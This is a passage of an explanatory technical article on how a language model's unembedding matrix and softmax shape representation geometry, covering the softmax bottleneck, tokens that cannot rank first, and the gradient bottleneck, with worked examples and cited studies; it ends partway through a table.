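# How the unembedding matrix and softmax shape language model representation geometry

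## From hidden state to next-token probabilities

A language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At every position in a text, it gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all of its computation runs on vectors, which are lists of a few thousand numbers. The model turns a vector into probabilities only at the end, by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix and normalising the resulting scores with the softmax function.

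The training signal reaches the rest of the network through this output step, so the step can influence the geometry of the model's representations. Geometry here means which vectors point in similar directions, how long they are, and how many directions they spread over. Researchers use it to work out what a model has encoded and where. To interpret their measurements, they need to know how much of the geometry comes from the output step itself.

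### The path of one token position

The tokeniser assigns the last token of a prompt an integer between 1 and V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. That integer selects one row of the input embedding matrix, which has V rows and d columns, where d is the width of the model. The row is the token's input embedding, the vector with which the position starts. Each layer returns an array of the same shape as its input, and skip connections add what the layer computes to that input (Press, 2025, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*). The additions come from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The running sum at a position is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is a hidden state, written h.

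After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream vector. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a form of normalisation that divides the vector by its overall scale and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The result is the final hidden state, the only vector that the unembedding receives. Because of the division, the model can become more confident only by changing the direction of the residual stream vector, not by lengthening it.

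The unembedding matrix W also has V rows and d columns. The row that belongs to token a is its token vector, w_a, and the dot product of that row with the final hidden state is the token's logit, an unnormalised score:

z_a = w_a · h, or for all tokens at once, z = Wh.

The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

p_a = exp(z_a) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to one. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. Generation needs only the prediction at the last position, but in training, as Press notes, the model predicts the next token at every position, so the loss depends on the final hidden state at each one.

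Qwen lists Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from 2026, as having a width of 2,560, 32 layers and a vocabulary of 248,320 entries, some of them padding. The unembedding matrix alone holds 636 million numbers, about 16% of the model's nominal four billion parameters, according to *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026). Each final hidden state of 2,560 numbers determines 248,320 logits, or 97 per coordinate. Across the 23 model families whose dimensions Kadav and colleagues collected, the ratio of vocabulary size V to width d runs from about 10 in OpenELM-3B to 125 in XGLM-1.7B. This imbalance limits the rank of a model's output, a limit called the softmax bottleneck.

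### One matrix or two

The input embedding matrix and the unembedding matrix have the same shape, so a model can use one table for both (tied) or learn two separate tables (untied). Ofir Press and Lior Wolf, and separately Hakan Inan and colleagues, introduced tying in 2017 for recurrent networks, an older architecture, where it saved parameters and improved predictions. According to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026), GPT-2, BERT and Gemma adopted tying, while many models with several billion parameters, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2, do not use it. In the Qwen3 family, models of up to 4 billion parameters are tied and those of 8 billion or more are untied. Its successor seems to follow the same rule, since Qwen marks the 4B model's output as tied to the token embedding but does not mark the 9B model's, which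 has the same vocabulary and a width of 4,096.

Model size explains much of this. The two tables make up over 73% of all parameters in Pythia 70M, an untied research model, but about 9% in the 2.8B version, so sharing one table saves a much larger fraction of a small model's parameters. The extra parameters of a second table also don't always help. *onóna* (2026) proposes a variant of tying with two shared tables. In its experiments, the untied model at 142 million parameters finished training with a slightly higher loss than the tied one.

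The choice matters for geometry because an input embedding has to be useful to the first layer, whereas a token vector has to separate one possible next token from the others. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that in untied models the two vectors of the same token are largely orthogonal, and Lopardo and colleagues measured a mean cosine similarity of 0.012 in an untied OLMo-1B. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.) Two separately learned tables need not use the same axes, so that figure alone proves little. But even after Lopardo and colleagues fitted the best linear map from the input table to the output table, the mean cosine rose only to 0.574.

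They then compared both tables with the single table of a tied OLMo-1B. After the same kind of fitting, the tied table matched the untied output table better (0.719) than the untied input table (0.525). The two OLMo runs used different versions of their training data, so tying was not the only difference between them, but comparing GPT-Neo with Pythia gave the same ordering. Measurements of a tied table therefore probably mostly describe an unembedding.

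### What the softmax ignores

Divide the probability of token a by that of token b. Both have the same denominator, which cancels and leaves exp(z_a) / exp(z_b) = exp(z_a − z_b). Taking the logarithm gives the log-odds of the two tokens:

log(p_a / p_b) = z_a − z_b = (w_a − w_b) · h.

This is the log-odds identity. The absolute size of a logit has no meaning in itself, and neither does the absolute position of a token vector; only differences between token vectors enter the prediction. The identity also has a simple geometric reading. The hidden states for which a and b are equally likely form a flat surface through the origin, at right angles to w_a − w_b, and the log-odds grow in proportion to the distance from that surface. (Some models add a learned constant, a bias, to each logit. The difference of the two biases then joins the right-hand side.)

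In a model with d = 2 and four tokens, let the token vectors be A = (1,0), B = (0,1), C = (−1,−1) and D = (0,0), and let the final hidden state be h = (2,0). The logits are 2, 0, −2 and 0, and the softmax converts them to probabilities of about 0.78, 0.10, 0.01 and 0.10. The log-odds of A over B are (1,−1) · (2,0) = 2, so A is about 7.4 times as likely as B. A short token vector does not make a token improbable, since D has a vector of length zero and is as likely as B.

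Now add the same vector c to every row of W. Each logit becomes (w_a + c) · h = z_a + c · h. The extra term c · h changes from one context to the next, but within a context it is the same number for every token, so a factor of exp(c · h) appears in the numerator and the denominator of the softmax and cancels. No probability changes, for any hidden state whatever. This is the common-shift identity. With c = (10,10) the example becomes:

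| Token | Vector | Logit | Probability | Vector after shift | Logit after shift | Probability after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.78 | (11, 10) | 22 | 0.78 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.10 | (10, 11) | 20 | 0.10 |
| C | (−1, −1) | −2 | 0.01 | (9, 9) | 18 | 0.01 |
| D | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.10 | (10, 10) | 20 | 0.10 |

The shift raised the cosine similarity of A and B from 0 to 0.995, and that of A and C from −0.71 to 0.999. Before it, A, B and C pointed in clearly different directions, and D had no direction because its length was zero. Now all four point in nearly the same direction, yet the original and shifted models make identical predictions in every context. A model's predictions therefore don't determine the cosine similarities between its token vectors. This matters in practice because the token vectors of trained models tend to drift in a shared direction.

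Kadav and colleagues checked the identity on real models. They subtracted multiples of the average token vector from every row and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. For models with an ordinary linear output, the divergence was at most about a billionth, which is rounding error.

However, the identity holds only in exact arithmetic, and computers round numbers. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) gives an example with eleven logits, one at 128.5 and ten at 128. If the computer rounds the largest down to 128, its probability falls from 0.142 to 0.091. Large common shifts make such errors more likely because they produce large logits. Storing the weights at low precision exposes the same problem. When Kadav and colleagues rounded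 the unembedding of Phi-4-mini to four bits per weight, the divergence from the original model was 1.23. Subtracting four times the average token vector before rounding reduced this to 0.35.

Gemma 4 is also an exception by design, because it passes its logits through a function that flattens large values (soft-capping) before the softmax, so a common shift no longer cancels. With a cap of 30, the shift in the example would lower the log-odds of A over B from 2.0 to about 1.3. In tied models, the identity holds only where the table is used for output, since adding c to the shared table would also add c to every input embedding and so change what the first layer receives.

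The same is not true of hidden states. Adding a constant vector b to every final hidden state changes the logits to W(h + b) = Wh + Wb. The term Wb is a fixed list of V numbers, in general a different one for each token, so it biases every prediction towards some tokens and away from others. In the original four-token model, b = (0,3) adds 0, 3, −3 and 0 to the logits. For h = (2,0), this raises the probability of B from 0.10 to 0.71 and lowers that of A from 0.78 to 0.26. Subtracting the average from a set of token vectors before measuring angles therefore removes nothing that the predictions depend on, but subtracting the average from final hidden states removes a bias that the model may well be using, for example to keep common tokens likely. Other changes of coordinates can also leave the predictions unchanged, but they have to alter W and h together.

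### Features and linear readouts

Much of the interest in geometry comes from the search for features, which are properties of the text that the model represents internally, such as the language of a passage or whether its subject is plural. Features rarely correspond to single neurons. They are more often directions or regions in the model's vector space, according to *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025). The paper computes a direction for each of 28 scales, such as kind to cruel, by averaging the differences between the embedding vectors of ten pairs of opposite words. In Gemma 3 models, the positions of 301 words along these directions correlated with human ratings of the same words at between 0.3 and 0.7. However, these embedding vectors come from a table with one vector per word regardless of context, so a direction that works on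 them may not work on hidden states.

The linear probe is the standard tool for examining hidden states. A researcher collects hidden states from texts for which a property is known, then fits a weight vector u and a constant β so that the score u · h + β predicts the property. For a yes-or-no property, a positive score means yes. *The Transformer Cookbook* describes the same form, a projection to a single number with a threshold at zero, as a very common way for theorists to treat a transformer as a classifier. A property is linearly decodable if a weighted sum of this kind can recover it.

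A vector can determine a property that is not linearly decodable. Suppose a property holds at (1,1) and (−1,−1) but not at (1,−1) and (−1,1). For any linear probe with bias β, the scores of the first two points add up to 2β, and so do the scores of the other two. The probe therefore cannot give positive scores to both points where the property holds and negative scores to both points where it doesn't.

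By the log-odds identity, the comparison of any two tokens is a linear readout of the final hidden state, with u = w_a − w_b and β = 0. The architecture guarantees this, so finding it is not evidence of what the model has learned. The guarantee doesn't cover the language of a passage, because there may be no single pair of tokens that represents it. Nor does it cover token comparisons at a middle layer, because the remaining layers can still transform the hidden state before the unembedding is applied.

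The formulas also leave much for training to determine. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models for *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* and found that the number of directions over which the unembedding is effectively spread depended strongly on batch size (how much text goes into each update) and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero). Neither setting appears in the equations for the output. Which properties of a model's representations does this output step force, which does it merely favour, and which does it leave open?

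## The rank limit on output distributions

Suppose a model predicts the next token in thousands of contexts, and the logarithms of its probabilities go into a matrix with one row per context. The output step limits the rank of this matrix, which is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). The rank can exceed the model's width by at most one, however many layers the model has. In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) named this limit and argued that it leaves language models without enough capacity for natural language.

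Discussions of the softmax bottleneck often conflate three claims. The first, that a model of a given width cannot match certain sets of distributions, is a theorem. The second, that some tokens can never be the model's top prediction, depends on where training has put the token vectors. The third, that the limit makes models predict worse, must be tested by experiment, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the theorem might suggest.

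### Why the rank cannot exceed d + 1

Let H be the N × d matrix whose rows are the final hidden states of N contexts. Let Z and L be the corresponding N × V matrices of logits and log-probabilities. The proof takes three steps.

1. Each logit is the dot product of a hidden state and a token vector, so Z = HWᵀ. Every row of Z is a weighted sum of the d rows of Wᵀ, and the rank of Z is therefore at most d.
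2. The softmax subtracts the same number from every logit in a row: log p_ia = z_ia − s_i, where s_i = log Σ_j exp(z_ij). In matrix form, L = Z − s1ᵀ, where s is the column of the N numbers s_i and 1ᵀ is a row of V ones.
3. Every row of s1ᵀ is a multiple of the same row of ones, so its rank is at most one. The rank of a difference is at most the sum of the two ranks, which gives rank(L) ≤ d + 1.

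A learned bias adds a rank-one matrix and raises the limit to d + 2. The proof does not cover soft-capping, which Gemma 4 uses, because it applies a nonlinear function to each logit separately, and the resulting logit matrix is no longer a product of two thin matrices. The d entries of the hidden state still determine the whole distribution.

The same limit can be written as a set of equations. In any context, the list of V log-probabilities is a weighted sum of the d columns of W and a column of ones. Such lists fill at most d + 1 of the V available dimensions, so they satisfy at least V − d − 1 independent linear equations, and the equations are the same in every context. The four-token example has V = 4 and d = 2, which leaves one equation. The vectors of A, B and C add up to zero and the vector of D is zero, so

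log p_A + log p_B + log p_C = 3 log p_D.

The probability of D is therefore always the geometric mean of the other three, the cube root of their product. For h = (2,0), the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.776, 0.105 and 0.014. The cube root of their product is 0.105, which is the probability of D. No hidden state can give A, B and C a probability of 0.3 each and D the remaining 0.1. Qwen3.5-4B's output probabilities must satisfy at least 245,759 equations of this kind in every context.

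### The assumption about natural language

Let L* be the matrix of a language's true log-probabilities, assuming every token has nonzero probability in every context. Yang and colleagues state as a corollary that if d < rank(L*) − 1, then for any network and any parameters, the model's distribution differs from the true one in at least one context. This follows from the proof above, since a model that matched every context would have L = L*, and the rank of L is at most d + 1. The result also holds for infinitely many contexts, because a finite subset of them is enough to cause the mismatch. Conversely, a sufficiently flexible network can match the language exactly if d is at least the lowest rank that can be reached by adding a constant to each row of L*. Adding these constants leaves the distributions unchanged after the softmax but can lower the rank by one.

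The corollary applies to natural language only if L* has high rank, which Yang and colleagues hypothesize. They offer two indirect reasons, since nobody has access to the true distribution. First, language depends heavily on context. For example, after "north", the word "korea" is likely in an article on international politics and unlikely in a textbook on American history. Second, a low rank would mean that a few hundred basic components could produce every distribution by weighted addition, and they found no natural candidate for such components in linguistics or cognitive science. The second reason is weaker now that model widths have grown from a few hundred to several thousand.

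A more serious difficulty is that exact rank is a poor guide to the size of an error. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to a matrix of rank 10 generally gives it full rank but hardly changes the distributions. So even if L* has full rank, the corollary guarantees only that some error exists, and that error could be too small to notice.

Yang and colleagues supported the hypothesis by testing a remedy, the mixture of softmaxes. This model computes several hidden states for each context, applies the same unembedding and a softmax to each, and takes a weighted average of the resulting distributions. The logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms, so the proof no longer applies. On Penn Treebank, a small corpus with a 10,000-word vocabulary, an ordinary recurrent model of width 400 produced log-probabilities of rank 400, while a mixture of width 280 reached 9,981. Perplexity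 (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) fell from 57.3 to 54.4 with a similar number of parameters. On a much larger corpus, it fell from 42.8 to 37.1.

One control averaged the hidden states before a single softmax. This adds nearly the same components as a mixture of softmaxes but leaves the rank at 280, and it gave smaller gains on one corpus and none on the other. Mixtures did not help models that predict single characters, whose vocabulary is too small for the limit to matter. Training with mixtures usually took two to three times as long. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) replaced the softmax with another function that avoids the limit without extra parameters, and it also performed better than the ordinary softmax. Large models nevertheless kept the single softmax.

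It is hard to tell how much of these gains came from rank, because a mixture also changes how gradients flow back into the network. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) describes a related method that combines the usual output distribution with a second distribution over tokens that have already appeared in the text. The method improved models at every size tested, up to 1.7 billion parameters, and Godey and Artzi attribute most of the improvement to relief from the gradient bottleneck. The same explanation could account for part of the 2017 gains.

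### Tokens that can never rank first

If a token vector is a weighted average of other token vectors, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so in every context at least one of the other tokens is at least as likely. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, state this as a theorem about the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the token vectors (in two dimensions, the outline of a rubber band around them). A token whose vector lies inside the hull is never the single most likely token. Its probability therefore cannot exceed 1/2, and the cap is often lower.

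The token D in the four-token example is such a case. Its vector (0,0) is the average of A, B and C, which form a triangle around it. Its logit is always 0, so its probability is

p_D = 1 / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + 1).

The logits of A, B and C add up to zero, so the geometric mean of their exponentials is 1. The ordinary mean of positive numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean, so the three exponentials add up to at least 3. Therefore p_D ≤ 1/4, with equality only at h = (0,0). Even if D always followed a particular prompt in the training text, the model would still have to give at least three quarters of the probability to A, B and C.

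D can never be the least likely token either, since an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it. Four tokens have 24 possible orderings by probability. Six of them put D first and six put it last. The other twelve all occur for some hidden state. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, point out that four tokens in two dimensions allow twelve orderings whatever the weights are, unless the vectors line up in some special way, so training only determines which twelve are possible.

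D is limited by its position inside the hull of the other token vectors, not by the short length of its own vector. Without C, D is a corner of the triangle formed by the remaining vectors, and h = (−5,−5) gives it a probability of 0.99. Shifting all the token vectors by the same amount makes no difference, because the hull moves with them. The theorem assumes that the logits have no bias, but with h = (0,0), any positive bias for D alone would make it the most probable token. Demeter and colleagues found that the biases in one of their models were small, averaging −0.13 for the interior words, and that these words still received little probability.

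Demeter and colleagues looked for interior words, whose embeddings lie inside the convex hull of the other words' embeddings, in small recurrent models with widths of 50, 100 and 200. Computing the hull exactly was too slow above about ten dimensions, so they used an approximate method. In a ten-dimensional check, it found 68% of the interior words with almost no false alarms. It classified 2,064 words as interior in an ordinary model of width 200. They recorded the highest probability each word received on the training text, and the average over the top 500 words in each group was 0.1% for interior words and 99% for the others. Interior words tend to be rare, which could explain some of this gap, but a trigram model gave the top interior words 12.5%.

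The overall effect on perplexity was small, though. Combining one of the mixture models with the three-word counts, in contexts likely to precede an interior word, lowered test perplexity only from 67.4 to 67.0. The effect on interior words also shrank with width. In the mixture models, their average highest probability rose from 0.4% at width 50 to 40% at width 200.

Grivas and colleagues replaced the approximate method with an exact one and applied it to models that people actually used. Token a can rank first if some h satisfies

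(w_j − w_a) · h + (b_j − b_a) < 0 for every other token j,

where b_j is the bias of token j. These are linear inequalities, so a linear programme (a standard method for optimising under such constraints) either finds a suitable h or proves that none exists. Running it for every token would have taken too long, so they tried a quick search beforehand. The search starts with h equal to the token's own vector. If another token wins there, it reflects h across the surface on which the two are equally likely, and it repeats this up to 2,500 times. Only the tokens for which the search fails go to the linear programme.

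None of the seven language models that Grivas and colleagues tested, which included GPT-2 and BERT, had a token that could never rank first. The quick search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Of 143 translation models, 13 had such tokens, and all 13 came from one family with a width of 512. Most of the affected tokens were single characters, and only two were word stems. One of these, "erecti", had entered the vocabulary through misspellings and rare medical terms. Grivas and colleagues concluded that the tokens were unlikely to affect translation quality.

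Width is the likely reason for this. In many dimensions, two random vectors are nearly at right angles. A hidden state that points along one token vector therefore gives that token a much larger logit than the rest, so almost every token is a corner of the hull. With 10,000 random token vectors, Grivas and colleagues expected no unreachable tokens once the width passed about 30. Trained token vectors are not random, but a width of several thousand leaves a wide margin. However, the exact search proves only that a suitable hidden state exists. The earlier layers may be unable to produce that state from any real text, which would keep the token from ranking first for a reason unrelated to the unembedding.

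### Whether the limit makes predictions worse

The rank limit could in principle reduce accuracy. Grivas and colleagues cite a 2019 theorem by Ganea and others showing that the lowest achievable loss falls as the rank of the output layer rises. They also cite an older speech recognition system that used a low-rank output layer to cut its parameters by 30 to 50% without increasing word errors. In practice, it matters which parts of a distribution become less accurate when d numbers have to determine V probabilities.

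The rank limit alone does not prevent a model from giving the right token the highest probability with the right confidence. According to *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), two dimensions are enough in theory to make any token the most likely and to give it almost any probability that a top token can have. For example, if all V token vectors are equally spaced around a circle, a hidden state that points at one of them makes that token the most likely, and lengthening the hidden state raises that token's probability from 1/V towards 1. No real model could work this way, because with Qwen's vocabulary, neighbouring vectors would be so close together that a log-odds of 5 between their tokens would need a hidden state about 16 billion times as long as the token vectors.

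In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) extend the question from the top token to the top m. They prove bounds under which even a randomly initialised unembedding can produce accurate probabilities for the top m tokens, for "rather large values" of m, and support this with experiments on random and trained matrices. They also derive upper bounds on the number of probabilities that any trained matrix can specify. Because the log-odds among m tokens are m − 1 weighted sums of the d coordinates of h, no matrix can realise every combination of log-odds once m is greater than d + 1.

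A rough calculation, much cruder than their theorems, shows why a random matrix does so well. Let the token vectors be random and of length one, so that the dot product of any two is typically about 1/√d. Now build h by adding up the vectors of the m chosen tokens, each multiplied by roughly the same large number c. Each chosen token gets a logit near c, and adjusting the multipliers sets the log-odds among the chosen tokens to the desired values. Every other token gets a random logit with a typical size of c√(m/d), and the largest of V such logits is about √(2 ln V) times that. The chosen tokens stay on top as long as

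m < d / (2 ln V).

For the width and vocabulary of Qwen3.5-4B, this gives about 100 tokens. Training can improve on a random arrangement, for example by placing tokens that often compete where their log-odds are easy to adjust.

Matching the top tokens still leaves errors in the tail, the many tokens that should have almost no probability. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) treats the softmax bottleneck as one source of these errors. Text generators commonly discard every token below a probability threshold, but a threshold cannot keep a good token while discarding a bad one that the model ranks higher. The paper's method uses the unembedding matrix to identify tokens whose probabilities could be wrong because of the rank limit, regardless of how high those probabilities are.

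Tail errors can damage generated text while barely raising the loss. If a model wrongly puts 1% of its probability on unsuitable tokens and scales all other probabilities down in proportion, its loss rises by only 0.01 per token. But a 1,000-token text sampled from it without a threshold would contain about ten unsuitable tokens.

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) provides the most direct test of the high-rank hypothesis. The empirical next-token distribution of a string is the frequency with which each token follows that string in the training data. A model with unlimited flexibility would reproduce these frequencies exactly, because they minimise the training loss. Izzo computed them for the Pile, the public corpus used to train the Pythia models, and selected about 84,000 strings to cover a range of lengths and frequencies.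 Izzo measured error with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no token.

Izzo then removed every constraint except the rank limit. Instead of using a transformer to compute vectors from the text, Izzo gave each string its own trainable vector of 2,560 numbers, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and replaced the unembedding with a trainable matrix. Izzo trained the vectors and matrix together to fit the empirical distributions, and the result came far closer to them than any of the trained language models did, including the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. On these strings, the rank limit explains little of the gap between a model's predictions and its training data.

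Izzo concludes that the hypothesis of Yang and colleagues does not hold on this sample. That is a fair conclusion about approximation, which is what matters for predictions, but the original hypothesis concerned exact rank. The sample is also less demanding than a whole language. Half of the strings have an entropy of 0.24 nats or less, so one token usually dominates, and the circle example shows that distributions with a single certain token require very little rank. Izzo also raises the question of sample size. The 84,000 strings are very few compared with the roughly 300 billion predictions a Pythia model makes in training, and nobody knows whether the fit would remain as good with many more strings.

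Even so, the unembedding is not obviously the cause of the trained models' largest errors. Among strings that occur at least 10,000 times, the 12-billion-parameter model did worst where many continuations were possible, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the entropy of the empirical distribution and the error. For frequent strings with high entropy, however, its errors were smaller on longer inputs (a correlation of −0.70). The unembedding is the same for every input length, so Izzo looks for the cause in the rest of the transformer, which may be able to express more distributions when the input is longer. Very small models may be an exception, since the loss of some of them stops improving late in training as their unembedding collapses onto fewer directions.

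### What the limit says about hidden states

Final hidden states can have full rank despite the softmax bottleneck. The matrix L has low rank compared with V, but the final hidden states have only d coordinates, and the bound allows them to use every one. For example, Yang and colleagues measured an ordinary model of width 400 whose log-probabilities had rank 400, which is possible only if its final hidden states spread over nearly all 400 directions.

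Low-rank logits also don't imply low-rank hidden states. Suppose a model's hidden states have three coordinates, but the third column of its unembedding matrix is zero. The logits then have a rank of at most 2, but the hidden states can still vary freely along the third coordinate because it doesn't affect the logits. At a middle layer, which is followed by more nonlinear layers, the rank of the outputs implies nothing about which properties the layer stores or how it arranges them.

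The rank limit also doesn't determine how many features a hidden state can hold. In Qwen3.5-4B, the log-odds of token pairs alone give about 31 billion linear readouts of a single hidden state, although they cannot all vary independently. Two coordinates can hold V yes-or-no features if V token vectors are arranged around a circle and each feature is whether the hidden state points at a particular token. A linear probe with a suitable threshold can detect each feature, provided that only one is present at a time. If the features must be able to occur in every combination and each must stay linearly decodable, d coordinates can hold at most d of them. The number that fits therefore depends on how often features occur together, which cannot be inferred from the rank of the output matrix.

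## How the training signal reaches hidden states

The rank limit only loosely constrains how hidden states are arranged, so most of their structure has to come from training. Short formulas for the gradient at the unembedding give the direction in which training moves each final hidden state and each token vector.

### The two gradients

The training loss at one position is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to y, the token that actually came next:

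ℓ = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j).

A small rise in the logit z_a increases the last term at the rate exp(z_a) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_a. It lowers the term −z_y only if a is the correct token. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is therefore a prediction error:

g_a = p_a − 1 for the correct token, and g_a = p_a for every other token.

The V errors form the logit gradient g. Because z = Wh, the chain rule turns g into a gradient for the final hidden state and one for each token vector:

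∂ℓ/∂h = Wᵀg = Σ_a p_a w_a − w_y

∂ℓ/∂w_a = g_a h

Gradient descent moves the final hidden state h towards the correct token's vector and away from the probability-weighted average of all token vectors. Because h isn't a parameter, this happens through changes to the weights of earlier layers. Gradient descent also moves the correct token's vector in the direction of h, in proportion to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the correct token's probability. It moves every other token's vector in the opposite direction, in proportion to that token's probability. The updates to h and to the token vectors shrink as p_y approaches 1.

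In the four-token example with h = (2,0), the weighted average of the token vectors is (0.76, 0.09). If B is the correct token, h moves in the direction (0,1) − (0.76, 0.09) = (−0.76, 0.91). B's vector moves in the direction of h with weight 0.90, while the vectors of A, D and C move in the opposite direction with weights 0.78, 0.10 and 0.01. Adding the same vector to every row of W would not change the gradient on h, because w_y and the weighted average would shift equally. The errors sum to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the unweighted average of the token vectors unchanged, but Adam, the usual optimiser, changes it.

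The formula for h applies only to the final hidden state. During backpropagation, the final normalisation removes the part of the gradient that would only change the length of the residual stream vector, and each layer then transforms what remains. At a middle layer, the hidden state moves in a direction that the later layers would convert into movement towards w_y, and that direction need not resemble any token vector. A middle-layer hidden state also receives gradients from later positions that attend to it, whereas the final hidden state receives a gradient only from the prediction of its own next token.

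### The gradient bottleneck

The logit gradient g has V entries, but the hidden-state gradient, Wᵀg, has only d. We can split g into g∥, a weighted sum of the columns of W, and g⊥, which is perpendicular to all of them. Since Wᵀg⊥ = 0, g⊥ contributes nothing to the hidden-state gradient.

Suppose D is the correct token in the example. Its vector is zero, so its error of −0.90 contributes nothing to the gradient with respect to h. The errors of the other tokens push h in the direction (−0.76, −0.09), roughly towards the origin, where D's probability is highest. The norm of g⊥ is 87% of the norm of g.

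Nathan Godey and Yoav Artzi call this compression the gradient bottleneck and argue in *Lost in Backpropagation* that it slows language model training. Their theoretical argument covers many contexts at once, each with its own row in the logit matrix.

1. The logit matrix has rank at most d both before and after an update. The update is the difference of the two matrices, so its rank is at most 2d.
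2. The logit gradient over all contexts has a much higher rank. Take contexts that the training data always continues with the same token, such as "down-to-" followed by "earth", and choose one context for each such token. In the square block formed by these contexts and tokens, each diagonal entry is p − 1 and all other entries are positive probabilities. If the block leaves out even one token of the vocabulary, each diagonal entry is larger in size than the rest of its row combined. A matrix with this property has full rank. If the block covers the whole vocabulary, its rank is V − 1.
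3. An update of rank 2d therefore cannot equal the gradient. The smallest possible error depends on the gradient's remaining singular values, which measure how much of a matrix lies along each of its independent components.

The argument also applies to mini-batches late in training, because the model then spreads its probability over several continuations while a batch usually contains only one of them. It applies to a mixture of softmaxes too, because the gradient with respect to h has only d components, whatever function maps h to the logits.

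A rank argument does not give the size of the error, here or for the softmax bottleneck, so how much of the gradient the unembedding transmits has to be measured. Godey and Artzi found that fewer than 1,000 components reproduce 70% of the logit gradient of Pythia-1B, though reproducing 99.9% takes up to 30,000 components for a batch of 500,000 tokens. Pythia-1B has a width of 2,048, so a well-chosen update of rank 4,096, twice the width, could reproduce most of the gradient.

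### What it means to lose 95 to 99% of the norm

Godey and Artzi computed a basis for the logit directions that Wᵀ maps to zero in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3. They then projected the logit gradients from 10,000 web documents onto this basis. Between 95 and 99% of the gradient norm lay in these lost directions. The cosine similarity between the full gradient and the surviving part was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3.

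The two results are really one. The parts g∥ and g⊥ are perpendicular, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

(‖g⊥‖ / ‖g‖)² + (‖g∥‖ / ‖g‖)² = 1,

and the second ratio is exactly the cosine between g and its surviving part. A loss of 98% implies a cosine of 0.20, and losses of 95 and 99% imply 0.31 and 0.14. The cosine therefore confirms nothing beyond the loss. The equation also shows that the surviving part has 14 to 31% of the original norm. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, gives the surviving share as 1 to 5%, but squared norms add up to the total, whereas norms do not.

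The share of the logit gradient that is lost depends little on what the model has learned. A random projection from V to d dimensions keeps on average d/V of the squared norm, or about √(d/V) of the norm. For a vocabulary of about 50,000, that is 10% of the norm at the width of Pythia-70M (512) and 23% at the width of Pythia-2.8B (2,560). The discarded component has 99.5% and 97.4% of the original norm, respectively. The notes Godey and Artzi released with the trained models in *Gradient Bottleneck* confirm that the learned matrix behaves like a random projection, not like the best projection of the same rank. In OLMo2-1B, the share lost stayed nearly constant from early in training, even though a few directions carry most of the logit gradient.

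The amount of gradient lost in projection from the logits to the hidden state is also a questionable measure of harm to training. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, the exact gradient with respect to h is Wᵀg. For a single hidden state, a small step of a given length therefore lowers the loss most in the direction −Wᵀg. Changing h can only change the logits by weighted sums of the columns of W, and the lost part of g describes changes that no such sum can produce. *Lost in Backpropagation* reports that updating the logits along the full gradient lowers the loss by orders of magnitude more than an equally large logit change made through the hidden states. But no model of width d can make the unrestricted update, so the comparison doesn't estimate how much a better training method could gain.

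The surviving signal does blur the distinctions between tokens. A step of size η in the final hidden state changes the logit of token a by

η w_a · (w_y − Σ_j p_j w_j),

so tokens whose vectors resemble that of the correct token tend to rise with it. In GPT-2, for the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907", the signal for "May" also reinforced other months, which would be reasonable continuations, as well as "Might", "Must" and "Mayhem", which would not. Godey and Artzi treat this spread as noise. Some of it is probably useful, since it lets a model learn about several related tokens from one example, but the geometry of W determines which tokens share the signal, whether or not they suit the context.

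### Does the bottleneck slow training?

The controlled training runs in *Lost in Backpropagation* are better evidence than the projection figure because they measure learning directly. Godey and Artzi trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters each on 11 billion tokens. The models had the same six-layer transformer, with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 49,152, and differed only in the rank of the unembedding matrix. Godey and Artzi limited this rank to r by building the matrix as the product of a V × r matrix and an r × 4,096 matrix.

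The table gives the mean score on six benchmarks and the perplexity on LAMBADA, both measured after training. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage. The second column gives the share of the norm that a random projection of the same rank would keep, calculated from the formula above.

| Head rank r | √(r/V) | Mean benchmark score (%) | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.03 | 42.0 | 406.6 |
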